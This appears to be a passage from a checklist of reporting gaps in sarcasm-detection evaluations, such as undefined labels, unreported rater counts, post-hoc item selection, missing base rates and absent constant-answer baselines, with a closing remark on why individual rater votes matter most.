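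- The report doesn't say whether "sarcastic" means intended or perceived, or who the readers were.
- It gives one label per item but not the number of raters or the voting rule.
- The designers removed disputed items without saying how many, or chose them after seeing which ones the models got wrong.
- It gives F1 or precision on a balanced test but not the rate of sarcasm in ordinary text.
- It excludes neutral answers, refusals or unusable replies and doesn't report coverage for each gold label.
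- It doesn't compare the model with the best constant answer.
- It claims that a model understands ambiguity but has no evidence of which items people found ambiguous.
- A few raters judged everything, and the confidence interval reflects only the number of items.

Leaving out the raters' individual votes is the hardest omission to repair, because nobody can recover them from the final labels. If the designers have published the items and the models' answers, researchers can often calculate a constant-answer baseline or a different average later.
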